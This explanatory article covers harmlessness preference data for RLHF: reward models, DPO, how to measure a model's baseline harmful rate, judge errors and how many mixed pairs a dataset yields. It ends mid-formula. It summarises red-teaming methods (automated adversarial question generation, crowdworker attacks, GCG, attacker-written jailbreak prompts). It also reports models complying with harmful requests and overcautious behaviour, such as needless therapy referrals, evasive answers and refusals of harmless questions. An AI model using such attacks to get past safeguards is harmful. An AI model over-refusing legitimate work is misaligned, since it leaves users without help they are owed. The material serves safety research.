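# Harmlessness datasets for RLHF: how often the starting model misbehaves and what its preference data can teach

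## Preference training and what a harmlessness dataset is meant to teach

A harmlessness preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses from a language model and a label marking which response is less harmful. Developers use such datasets in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that adjust a language model towards the responses people prefer. Safety was among the early uses of RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic used it to make an assistant both more useful and harder to provoke into harmful answers. How much such a dataset can teach depends on how often the model that wrote the responses behaves harmfully.

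The difficulty shows in an example from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), where a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. One response recommends an app, which the researchers made up. Another calls the plan an invasion of privacy, advises against it and warns of legal trouble. A labeller marks the refusal as less harmful. If the labeller instead had to choose between that refusal and a flat "No, I won't help with that," they would probably pick the more polite one.

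The label on the refusal and the app recommendation teaches a model that helping with the break-in is worse than declining. Since neither of the two refusals helps anybody break in, the label on that pair can't teach anything about harm. A model that trains on it learns that polite refusals are better than curt ones, which is useful, but it could learn the same preference for politeness from two answers about a shop's refund policy.

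A *mixed pair* has one harmful and one harmless response, a *safe-safe pair* has two harmless responses, and an *unsafe-unsafe pair* has two harmful ones, though its label can still record which is worse. Some labelling rules explicitly add another criterion for safe-safe pairs. The labelling prompt in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) asks for the more harmless response, or the more helpful one if both are equally harmless. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) gives the same rule as a formula for merging two sets of labels, which uses the helpfulness label if both responses are harmless. Under such a rule, the label on a safe-safe pair is a helpfulness label by design.

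### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a raw pretrained model, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then continues with scraps of web text about gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

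Instruction tuning turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests, by training it to imitate good responses to example requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. This stage of its training used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations by hired labellers.

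Next comes the collection of preferences. The InstructGPT labellers saw between four and nine responses to a prompt and ranked them, so one prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Training pushes that number up for preferred responses and down for the others. (Anthropic's 2022 papers call it a preference model.)

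Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The *policy*, meaning the model in training seen as a probability distribution over responses, writes an answer to each prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm shifts probability towards answers that score well. The danger is that the policy finds text the reward model overrates. Bai and colleagues found that reward scores became a less reliable guide to quality the higher the policy pushed them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they began with:

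$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed copy of the starting model. The log ratio is zero when the policy and the starting model give the response the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours the response more. Its average over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalises this divergence, and its value varies a lot in practice. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

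The best possible policy under this trade-off gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) base their method in *Direct Preference Optimization* on this result. The ideal policy therefore re-weights responses that the starting model could already produce.

### From a label to a gradient

Reward models need a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

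$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r(B) - r(A))}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the wifi refusal a score of 2 and the app recommendation a score of 0. The formula yields $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88, which is the model's predicted probability that a labeller will prefer the refusal. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeller's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.13 if the labeller prefers the refusal and 2.13 if the labeller prefers the app recommendation, in which case training changes the scores much more.

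Only the gap between scores enters the formula. Scores of 102 and 100 give the same 88%, and Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. So a pairwise label can rank two responses but can't show whether either is harmful. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) also asked crowdworkers to label each response on its own as safe or unsafe, across 14 categories of harm. Their "cost model" learns from both the rankings and these labels, and the labels push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. With these labels, even a pair of safe responses carries some information about harm.

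Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the policy straight on the pairs. For any response $y$, let $s(y)$ be the shift in its log-probability since training began:

$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss is then:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w) - s(y_l))\big)\right]$$

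The preferred response is $y_w$ and the other is $y_l$. $s(y_w)$ measures how much more likely the preferred response is under the current policy than under the reference model, and $s(y_l)$ does the same for the rejected one. Their difference measures how far training has moved the policy towards the labeller's choice. The coefficient $\beta$ scales that difference and has the same role as in the drift penalty. As in Bradley-Terry, the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the result into a probability. The negative logarithm turns that probability into a loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the loss over the dataset.

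At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both shifts are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69, regardless of its content. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) sets $\beta$ to 0.1. If training then doubles the probability of the wifi refusal and halves that of the app recommendation, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63 at this setting. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly.

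The loss contains no measure of harm. If a pair consists of two refusals and the curt one is marked as rejected, the same update lowers its probability, even though it was safe. Basic DPO also never samples from the policy during training. It trains on the responses in the dataset, which are *off-policy* if another model wrote them. The reinforcement-learning stage scores the policy's own responses, which are *on-policy*.

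### Starting model, generating model and judge

Arguments about harmlessness data go wrong when people mix up three roles in a training run. The *starting model* receives the preference training. The *generating model* wrote the responses in the dataset. The *judge*, a person or a classifier, decides whether a response is harmful.

The model that wrote the responses in a preference dataset can be very different from the model trained on them. In one DPO experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's public comparisons. These are about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses from a large model whose identity the researchers did not know, with labels from people. GPT-4 then assessed the results for helpfulness, not harm. By contrast, most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the supervised models that were then trained with reinforcement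 learning. Dai and colleagues likewise sampled responses from the model they were training.

The generating model's behaviour determines which kinds of pair the dataset contains. The starting model's behaviour determines how much there is to fix, and the judge determines which responses count as harmful. A harmful rate is close to useless here unless the model it describes is named.

The phrase "pretrained model" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it means a raw or *base* model, which *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) defines as one with no further optimisation for following instructions or for safety. In discussions of preference training, it often means whatever model existed just before the preference stage, which has usually had instruction tuning. Dai and colleagues, for example, started from Alpaca-7B, which is the base model LLaMA-7B with further training on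 52,000 instruction examples. Even a model labelled "base" may not fit the strict definition. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that more and more mainstream models are trained on instruction data during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* adds that training on other models' output cannot be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama or Mistral. Both instruction data and other models' output may well include refusals.

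A low rate of harmful behaviour in a model described as pretrained could be due to instruction tuning. Alpaca-style models are instruction-tuned, so measuring them doesn't show that raw pretraining yields mostly harmless behaviour.

### Why helpfulness gets its own labels

The most helpful answer to a harmful request tends to differ from the most harmless one. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The response that refuses and mentions the legal risks is more harmless, but the other response is more helpful because it is more complete and better organised. If crowdworkers only labelled which response was "better", each would have to decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and nobody reading the dataset later could tell how they had done it.

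Anthropic's researchers kept helpfulness and harmlessness data in separate datasets from the start, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a separate interface for the helpfulness comparisons. They then trained preference models on both kinds of data. A preference model that had learned mainly one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other, which showed that the two conflict. Ouyang and colleagues instead had their labellers put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. On a harmful request, a training label could therefore favour a response that an evaluator would mark down.

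*Constitutional AI* points out that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. Anthropic's earlier project had a milder version of this problem. Many of its policies recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure, which Bai and colleagues attributed to training too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. They thought "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on red-teaming prompts, which people write to draw out harmful responses. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The more recent recipe in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) addresses it in the preference pairs, which rank safe responses above unsafe ones for harmful prompts and proper answers above *over-refusals* (refusals of harmless requests) for safe prompts. A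 model that refuses everything therefore loses every comparison on the safe prompts.

### The claim and its two readings

The *baseline harmful rate* is the share of a model's responses that a judge finds harmful before any safety training. The central claim about harmlessness data is that if this rate is very low, preference training can teach the model little about harmlessness. This claim has two readings, which need different evidence.

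On the dataset reading, the problem is that a generating model that almost never misbehaves will mostly produce two harmless responses to a prompt. Few pairs will contain one harmful and one harmless response, so the labels will reflect tone, length or helpfulness. This is true no matter which model later trains on the data. Pairs of harmless responses can still be useful. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it, and they complained that their own data gave almost no guidance on responses of that quality. Pairs that compare a thoughtful refusal with a lazy one would provide some of that guidance, but almost no information about the difference between refusing and complying.

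On the policy reading, if the starting model rarely responds harmfully, training has little misbehaviour to remove, even with a dataset full of mixed pairs. An experimenter will also struggle to detect any improvement. In InstructGPT's evaluation, for example, labellers flagged outputs for problems such as violent content, sexual content and harmful advice, but these appeared too rarely on ordinary customers' prompts to show statistically significant differences between the models.

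The readings differ when the comparisons come from a model other than the starting model. Comparisons from a model that often complies with harmful requests may include many mixed pairs but change little in a starting model that already refuses such requests. A starting model that behaves badly could have a lot to learn but learn none of it from a dataset of polite refusals.

Bai and colleagues found that their preference models became less accurate at picking the preferred response when both responses in a pair scored highly. This finding concerns preference scores in general, not harm in particular. Accuracy fell partly because high-scoring responses had similar scores and partly because the dataset held few of them. Bai and colleagues therefore expected diminishing returns from further RLHF once a policy scored well.

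Other teams seem to have considered this problem when choosing their models. Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt. This helped at both stages, because the same model wrote the response pairs and was then trained on them. Kumar and colleagues started from versions of open models without their built-in safety guardrails, so that safe behaviour would have to come from the alignment training. They also kept only pairs in which their judge, GPT-4o-mini, found the preferred response safe and the other unsafe. These choices don't test the claim, because a test would need the same training run on a starting model that already behaves well.

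## The baseline harmful rate: what it is and how to measure it

A developer who wants to know whether a model misbehaves often enough for safety training to work with needs an estimate of the baseline harmful rate, $p$. The rate belongs to a model together with a set of prompts, a prompt format, some sampling settings and a judge. A figure such as "2% harmful" means little without them, because changing any one of them can move the rate a long way while the model stays the same. Written out, the rate is:

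$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid f(x))}\big[J(x,y)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $f$ is the format that wraps each prompt $x$, and $\pi$ is the model under the chosen sampling settings. The judge $J$ gives 1 for a harmful response $y$ and 0 for any other. In practice, researchers collect $n$ responses, count the $k$ that $J$ scores as 1, and estimate the rate as $k/n$.

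The choice of prompts alone can change the harmful rate tenfold. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. They had Gopher write half a million questions, giving it only the opening of a list of questions to ask someone. A classifier labeled 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive. They then used reinforcement learning to train the question-writer to provoke offensive replies, and the same chatbot's rate rose above 40%. But 78% of the new questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" A dataset built from these questions would contain many harmful responses, but most would be about being invisible.

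The measured harmful rate depends on sampling settings because a model can give many different answers to the same prompt. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it produces the same answer every time. A model that complies with a request in three out of ten random samples may always refuse it under greedy decoding, which gives a measured rate of zero on that prompt. Greedy decoding makes an experiment easy to repeat, but people who collect preference pairs need two different responses to each prompt, so they usually sample at random. The greedy rate can be very different from the harmful rate in the responses they collect.

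### Harmful responses, harmful abilities and refusals

A model's harmful rate differs from its ability to cause harm. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons (*System Card*, 2026). That judgement concerns what the model could do for somebody who got past its refusals and the safeguards around it, not how often it would help. Conversely, a small, weak model may agree to every request for bomb-making instructions but write steps that would never work. Whether those responses count towards $p$ depends on the judge.

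Toxicity scores measure how rude or hateful a text is, so a polite phishing email would get a low score. The text being scored is often a model's continuation of a sentence, not a response to a request.

If the refusal count is accurate, subtracting the refusal rate from 100% gives an upper limit on the harmful rate $p$. This limit may be close to $p$ for a capable chat model, but it is a poor estimate for a base model, which may repeat the instruction or produce gibberish. The subtraction counts those responses as harmful, although they are neither refusals nor harms.

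### Base models

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, although many researchers had assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. In 2024 a small group gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public set of such requests, to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They used greedy decoding and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average the base models refused 48% of the requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Someone outside the group later tested Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text called the Pile, and found that it refused 13%.

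None of these figures estimates $p$. Pythia often wrote nonsense, so it did not necessarily help with the other 87% of requests. Phrase matching can also miss refusals that open in an unusual way, which base models are more likely to write than chat models.

The prompt format had a large effect on Pythia. The 13% came from laying out each request as a bare dialogue between a user and an assistant. When the tester added a sentence describing the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, Pythia refused every request, though a number of these were "incompetent refusals", in which a model claims not to understand or not to be able to help. A base model predicts how a text will continue, and a text about a polite assistant might well continue with a refusal to help with a crime. Pythia would presumably refuse less often if the text introduced the speaker as a criminal's accomplice.

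The researchers warned against relying on their exact percentages, since small edits to a prompt can change what a base model writes. They also worried that ChatGPT's refusals had leaked into the pretraining data of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, which came out after it, so they included LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and some claimed that it was unable to do the task. After publishing, the researchers learned from a reader that developers may also filter the pretraining data of recent models. LLaMA 1 is therefore the only one of the three that provides much evidence about raw pretraining, and some of its refusals seem to reflect confusion more than caution.

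*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a more direct measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful response. The rate was 9.89% for an ordinary base model the researchers had trained, and changes to pretraining cut it to 2.92% and 1.01%. A developer can therefore infer very little about $p$ from the label "base."

### Tuning for helpfulness alone

Without safety examples, instruction tuning also teaches a model to answer harmful requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They then gave it malicious instructions, such as a request for a strategy to discriminate against gay people, read the first 50 responses, and found 44 (88%) unsafe. With a sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 76% to 94%.

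This is the base model that refused about half of the JailbreakBench requests in the 2024 experiment. The prompts and judges differed, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure the effect of the tuning. But the direction of the gap makes sense, because a model that has learned to follow instructions will write fewer confused replies and accidental refusals.

Bianchi and colleagues then added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to the 20,000 instructions. Each example paired a harmful request with a safe reply from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. Harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, which the researchers describe as adding about 3% of safety data. Adding that much hardly affected the model's scores on general benchmarks. However, the model with 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless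 questions that resembled harmful ones, such as where to shoot a photo.

These examples were demonstrations without preference labels. Including a few hundred of them in the instruction data can make $p$ much lower at the start of the preference stage, and developers sometimes include them by accident. Bianchi and colleagues also tested Guanaco, a model tuned on part of the public Open Assistant dataset. It gave 24 unsafe responses out of 50, which suggested to them that the dataset already contained some safety examples. Guanaco often said that something might be illegal and then suggested ways to do it anyway.

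The wording of the requests also changed the results. Even the version without safety data tended to answer safely when the researchers asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but it complied when they told it to write an argument for the same claim. A developer who estimates $p$ from opinion questions alone will probably get a figure much too low for instructions. Wording also mattered in training. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") later followed harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions.

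### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a fixed list of prompts, a person can react to what the model writes. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* covers 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers, who tried to make a model behave badly in conversation. Anthropic's researchers built four types of model in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, and assigned the workers to them at random.

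The plain model was given one example conversation, just enough to make it act as a chatbot. The prompted model was given 14 examples of an assistant being helpful, honest and harmless. The rejection-sampling model used the prompted model to generate 16 responses and a preference model to select the two least harmful. The fourth type was trained with RLHF.

In earlier tests with fixed prompts, the 14 examples made a model noticeably less toxic, especially at the largest size. But they made almost no difference when crowdworkers red teamed the model, and at 52 billion parameters the model without them looked slightly less harmful on one measure. The researchers suggested that the fixed prompts, from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, were less adversarial than conversations with people who wanted the model to fail.

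The 52-billion-parameter prompted model took part in 17,739 of the attacks, and its responses became the training data for the harmlessness preference model. A prediction based on the earlier toxicity tests would have underestimated the amount of harmful behaviour in that dataset.

Of the other two types, the RLHF models became harder to red team as they grew, according to the preference model's scores, although the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack, apparently because they tended to give evasive answers.

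On average the workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. This is a rate per conversation, and the share of harmful responses in the dataset could be far lower. At each turn the worker saw two responses and chose the more harmful one, so a four-turn conversation produced eight responses. If each response had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, about 34% of such conversations would contain at least one harmful response. Real responses aren't independent, because a harmful reply becomes part of the conversation that follows.

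People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations on the workers' five-point scale. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

### Errors by the judge

The judge's mistakes distort the measured rate most when $p$ is small. Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses and 100 of them are harmful, so $p$ is 1%. The judge has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of harmful responses, and a *specificity* of 99%, meaning it passes 99% of harmless ones. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful responses and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The reported rate is therefore 1.89%, almost double the true rate, and fewer than half of the flagged responses are harmful.

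If $q$ is the share of responses that the judge flags, $S_e$ the sensitivity and $S_p$ the specificity, then:

$$q = S_e\,p + (1 - S_p)(1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

$$p = \frac{q + S_p - 1}{S_e + S_p - 1}$$

In the example this is $0.0089/0.89$, or 1%, the correct rate. But the correction needs a very accurate specificity figure. If the developer assumes a specificity of 98.5% instead of 99%, the estimate drops to 0.44%, and at 98% it falls below zero. Telling these values apart takes a large hand-labelled sample, because a specificity of 99% means only one error in every 100 harmless responses.

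The same problem affects the 3.7% rate of offensive replies from the Gopher chatbot. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of inoffensive replies would produce that figure even if the chatbot were never offensive. Perez and colleagues found many plainly offensive replies, so the true rate wasn't zero, but they warned that a flawed classifier could produce many false positives. In that case, they wrote, it should only be used to select replies for other classifiers or people to check.

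*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives error rates for real judges. The researchers applied eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 responses from two older chat models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, under an automated attack called GCG. One researcher labelled every response by hand and found 48 harmful, or 4.6%. The harmful rates from the automatic judges ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. The table shows the errors of four judges. Its last two columns are calculated from the researchers' counts.

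| Judge | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | Harmless responses flagged (of 992) | Reported harmful rate | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 22% |

OpenAI Moderation's overall harmful rate is closer to the human figure than those of the other three judges, but only because its false negatives and false positives nearly cancel out. It missed most of the harmful responses, many of them misinformation, for which it has no category. It also flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, because it classifies the response without the request. A developer who checked only the overall rate might choose this judge as the best of the four and then mislabel most of the harmful responses.

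A judge's error rate can also differ between models. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 harmful responses from Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 from Llama-3. Its estimated harmful rates were 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while the human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%. Using the same sensitivity for both models in the correction formula would not fix this. The developer needs a hand-labelled sample from each model, and ideally from each kind of request, since 14 of the 16 harmful Llama-3 responses that the classifier missed answered requests for misinformation.

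Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. Refusal-phrase matching counts any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even an obviously absurd "fake news" story. Other judges assess whether the model did what was requested, or whether the text itself is unsafe. The human annotator's rule depended on the request. Steps for weapons or hacking counted as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but a fake news story counted only if it could plausibly cause harm. Wan and colleagues treat these labels as one reference point rather than the truth, which is sensible given that a single person made them.

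The harmful rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and counting scores of 3 or higher as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Researchers often leave such choices unstated. The same team reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 didn't define harmfulness and only five had developed their own definition.

### When no response is harmful

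A developer may test a model and find no harmful responses at all. This doesn't make $p$ zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harmful response in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 clean responses, the harmful rate could still be almost 3%. It takes about 300 to bring the upper bound down to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%. These bounds assume a judge that never misses a harmful response. With a less sensitive judge, the developer has to divide the approximate bound by the judge's sensitivity, so 300 clean responses from a judge that catches half of the harmful ones only rule out rates above 2%. The bounds also assume that responses are independent. A developer learns less from ten responses to each of 30 prompts than from one response to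 each of 300, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama2-7B had a harmful rate of 1.0% without any attack, with a confidence interval from 0.3% to 3.6%. After further safety training the rate was 0.0%, but the interval still reached 1.9%. (Intervals of this width are consistent with a test of about 200 responses.) The two intervals overlap so much that the result can't establish whether the training helped. This is a *floor effect*, because the rate started so close to zero that the test had almost no room to show an improvement. Under the GCG attack, one of the training methods reduced the rate from 58.0% to 3.5%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

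### Rates for released models

Released assistants have already had safety training, so their harmful rates aren't baselines in the strict sense. Those rates matter when a developer uses such a model to write responses for a new dataset or trains it further.

Anthropic tests its models on single requests that clearly violate its usage policy and publishes the share of harmless responses. *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts that share at 97.84%, or a harmful rate of about 2.2%. The harmful rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 0.8%. The 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives 98.76% harmless responses for Claude Opus 4.1 on English prompts. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on a later card, quotes 99.78% and calls the test saturated.

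These figures don't form a clean trend because Anthropic keeps changing the prompts. It refreshed some of them before testing Opus 4.1, and for Mythos Preview it added a category for illegal and controlled substances. Requests about illegal substances were the main reason Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower harmless rate than Claude Opus 5 when Anthropic tested it in September 2026.

A low harmful rate on single requests may not hold in longer conversations or when the model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. In tests of coding and computer use, run without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. A developer who chose Opus 5.5 to write responses for a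 dataset could therefore expect a higher harmful rate on agent tasks than on single requests.

The main safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use, chosen because existing models weren't yet responding well to them. OpenAI introduced these tests after its older ones had become nearly saturated, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across these evaluations.

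Choosing prompts in this way biases comparisons between models. For a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusal training, OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models. As OpenAI expected, the earlier models then refused less often than Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data, so Astra couldn't do well on them just because it had trained against that attacker. But that attacker also targeted the earlier models, and their harmful rates on its prompts would probably be lower if it had targeted Astra instead.

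## How much a preference pair says about harm

A developer who knows the baseline harmful rate $p$ can work out how many mixed pairs to expect before paying anyone to label them. Suppose the generating model writes two responses to one prompt, and each has an independent probability $p$ of being harmful. The chance that both are harmful is $p^2$, and the chance that both are harmless is $(1-p)^2$. A mixed pair can come about in two ways, with the harmful response first or second, and each way has probability $p(1-p)$. The mixed-pair rate is therefore:

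$$P(\text{mixed}) = 2p(1-p)$$

The table gives the expected number of each kind of pair in a dataset of 10,000.

| Harmful rate $p$ | Mixed | Safe-safe | Unsafe-unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 198 | 1 | 9,801 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 1,800 | 8,100 | 100 |
| 1% | 198 | 9,801 | 1 |
| 0.1% | about 20 | about 9,980 | about 0 |

Mixed pairs are most common when $p$ is 50%, and even then they make up only half of the dataset. At low rates the formula is close to $2p$, so a model that misbehaves a tenth as often yields about a tenth as many mixed pairs. To get 1,000 mixed pairs from a model that responds harmfully 1% of the time, a developer has to collect about 50,500 pairs.

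The formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$. A model that responds harmfully 99% of the time yields as few mixed pairs as one that does so 1% of the time, because it rarely writes a harmless response for the labeller to prefer. Pairs from a model that always complies with harmful requests are therefore as uninformative about the difference between harmful and harmless responses as pairs from a model that never complies.

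Judge errors compound the problem of a low harmful rate. The judge from the earlier example flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent and the harmful rate is 1%, it would classify about 371 of the 10,000 pairs as mixed, but about 194 of these would be safe-safe pairs with one harmless response flagged by mistake. If a developer kept only the pairs classified as mixed, more than half of the "harmful" responses in the dataset would be harmless.

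### When prompts differ

The calculation so far gives every prompt the same harmful rate, which real prompts don't have. Let $p_x$ be the rate on prompt $x$ and $m$ the average of these rates. The expected mixed-pair rate is the average of $2p_x(1-p_x)$. Because the average of $p_x^2$ equals $m^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p_x)$, this works out as:

$$\mathbb{E}[2p_x(1-p_x)] = 2m(1-m) - 2\operatorname{Var}(p_x)$$

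Variation between prompts can only lower the mixed-pair rate. Suppose a model always refuses half of the prompts and always complies with the other half. Its average harmful rate is 50%, which would give 5,000 mixed pairs in 10,000 if all prompts were alike. But each prompt gets either two refusals or two harmful answers, so no pairs are mixed, and the correction for the variance of 0.25 removes all 5,000.

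A milder case is probably closer to what developers encounter. If every prompt has a harmful rate of 5%, 10,000 pairs include 950 mixed ones. If a tenth of the prompts have a rate of 50% and the rest never draw out harm, the average is still 5%, but the number of mixed pairs falls to 500. The LLaMA model that Bianchi and colleagues tuned without safety data tended to be safe when asked for an opinion on a hateful claim and harmful when told to argue for it. In a prompt set with both kinds of request, harmful rates would vary widely between prompts, and an estimate based on the average alone would overstate the number of mixed pairs. Sampling several responses to each prompt in a pilot and counting the prompts that receive both harmful and harmless responses is safer.

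### Sampling more than two responses

A developer can also find mixed pairs by drawing more responses to each prompt. With $k$ independent samples, the chance of at least one harmful and at least one harmless response is:

$$P(\text{both kinds}) = 1 - (1-p)^k - p^k$$

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that all the responses are harmless and that all are harmful. If 1% of responses are harmful, a set of 16 includes both kinds about 15% of the time, compared with 2% for a set of two. If 0.1% are harmful, a set of 16 includes both kinds only 1.6% of the time.

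To raise the share of mixed pairs, in which one response is harmful and the other is safe, a developer has to find the harmful responses first and build pairs around them. If the developer labels all possible pairs instead, the expected share of mixed pairs stays at $2p(1-p)$ however many responses there are, where $p is the probability that a response is harmful. For example, if exactly one of sixteen responses is harmful, they form 120 pairs, of which 15 are mixed and 105 are safe-safe. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, which gives between 3 and 15 possible pairs.

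More samples also can't help with prompts that never draw out harmful responses. If an average harm rate of 1% comes from 2% of prompts with a rate of 50% each, 16 samples per prompt will include both harmful and harmless responses on about 2% of prompts, compared with about 15% if every prompt had a 1% rate.

### Information in a Bradley-Terry pair

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why mixed pairs matter to a reward model. Suppose the score has two parts:

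$$r(x,y) = w\,h(x,y) + v\,z(x,y)$$

The feature $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and $z$ measures something else, such as politeness. Safety training should make the weight $w$ negative. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers response $A$ to response $B$ is:

$$P = \sigma\big(w(h_A - h_B) + v(z_A - z_B)\big)$$

In a safe-safe pair both values of $h$ are 0, and in an unsafe-unsafe pair both are 1. In either case the difference in $h$ is zero, so $w$ is multiplied by zero and the prediction doesn't depend on it. These pairs can't teach the model how much harm should count, because the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is zero whichever response the labeller picks.

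Mixed pairs vary in how much they teach. Statisticians measure this with *Fisher information*, which describes how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to reward models. For the single weight $w$, with $v$ already known, their formula reduces to:

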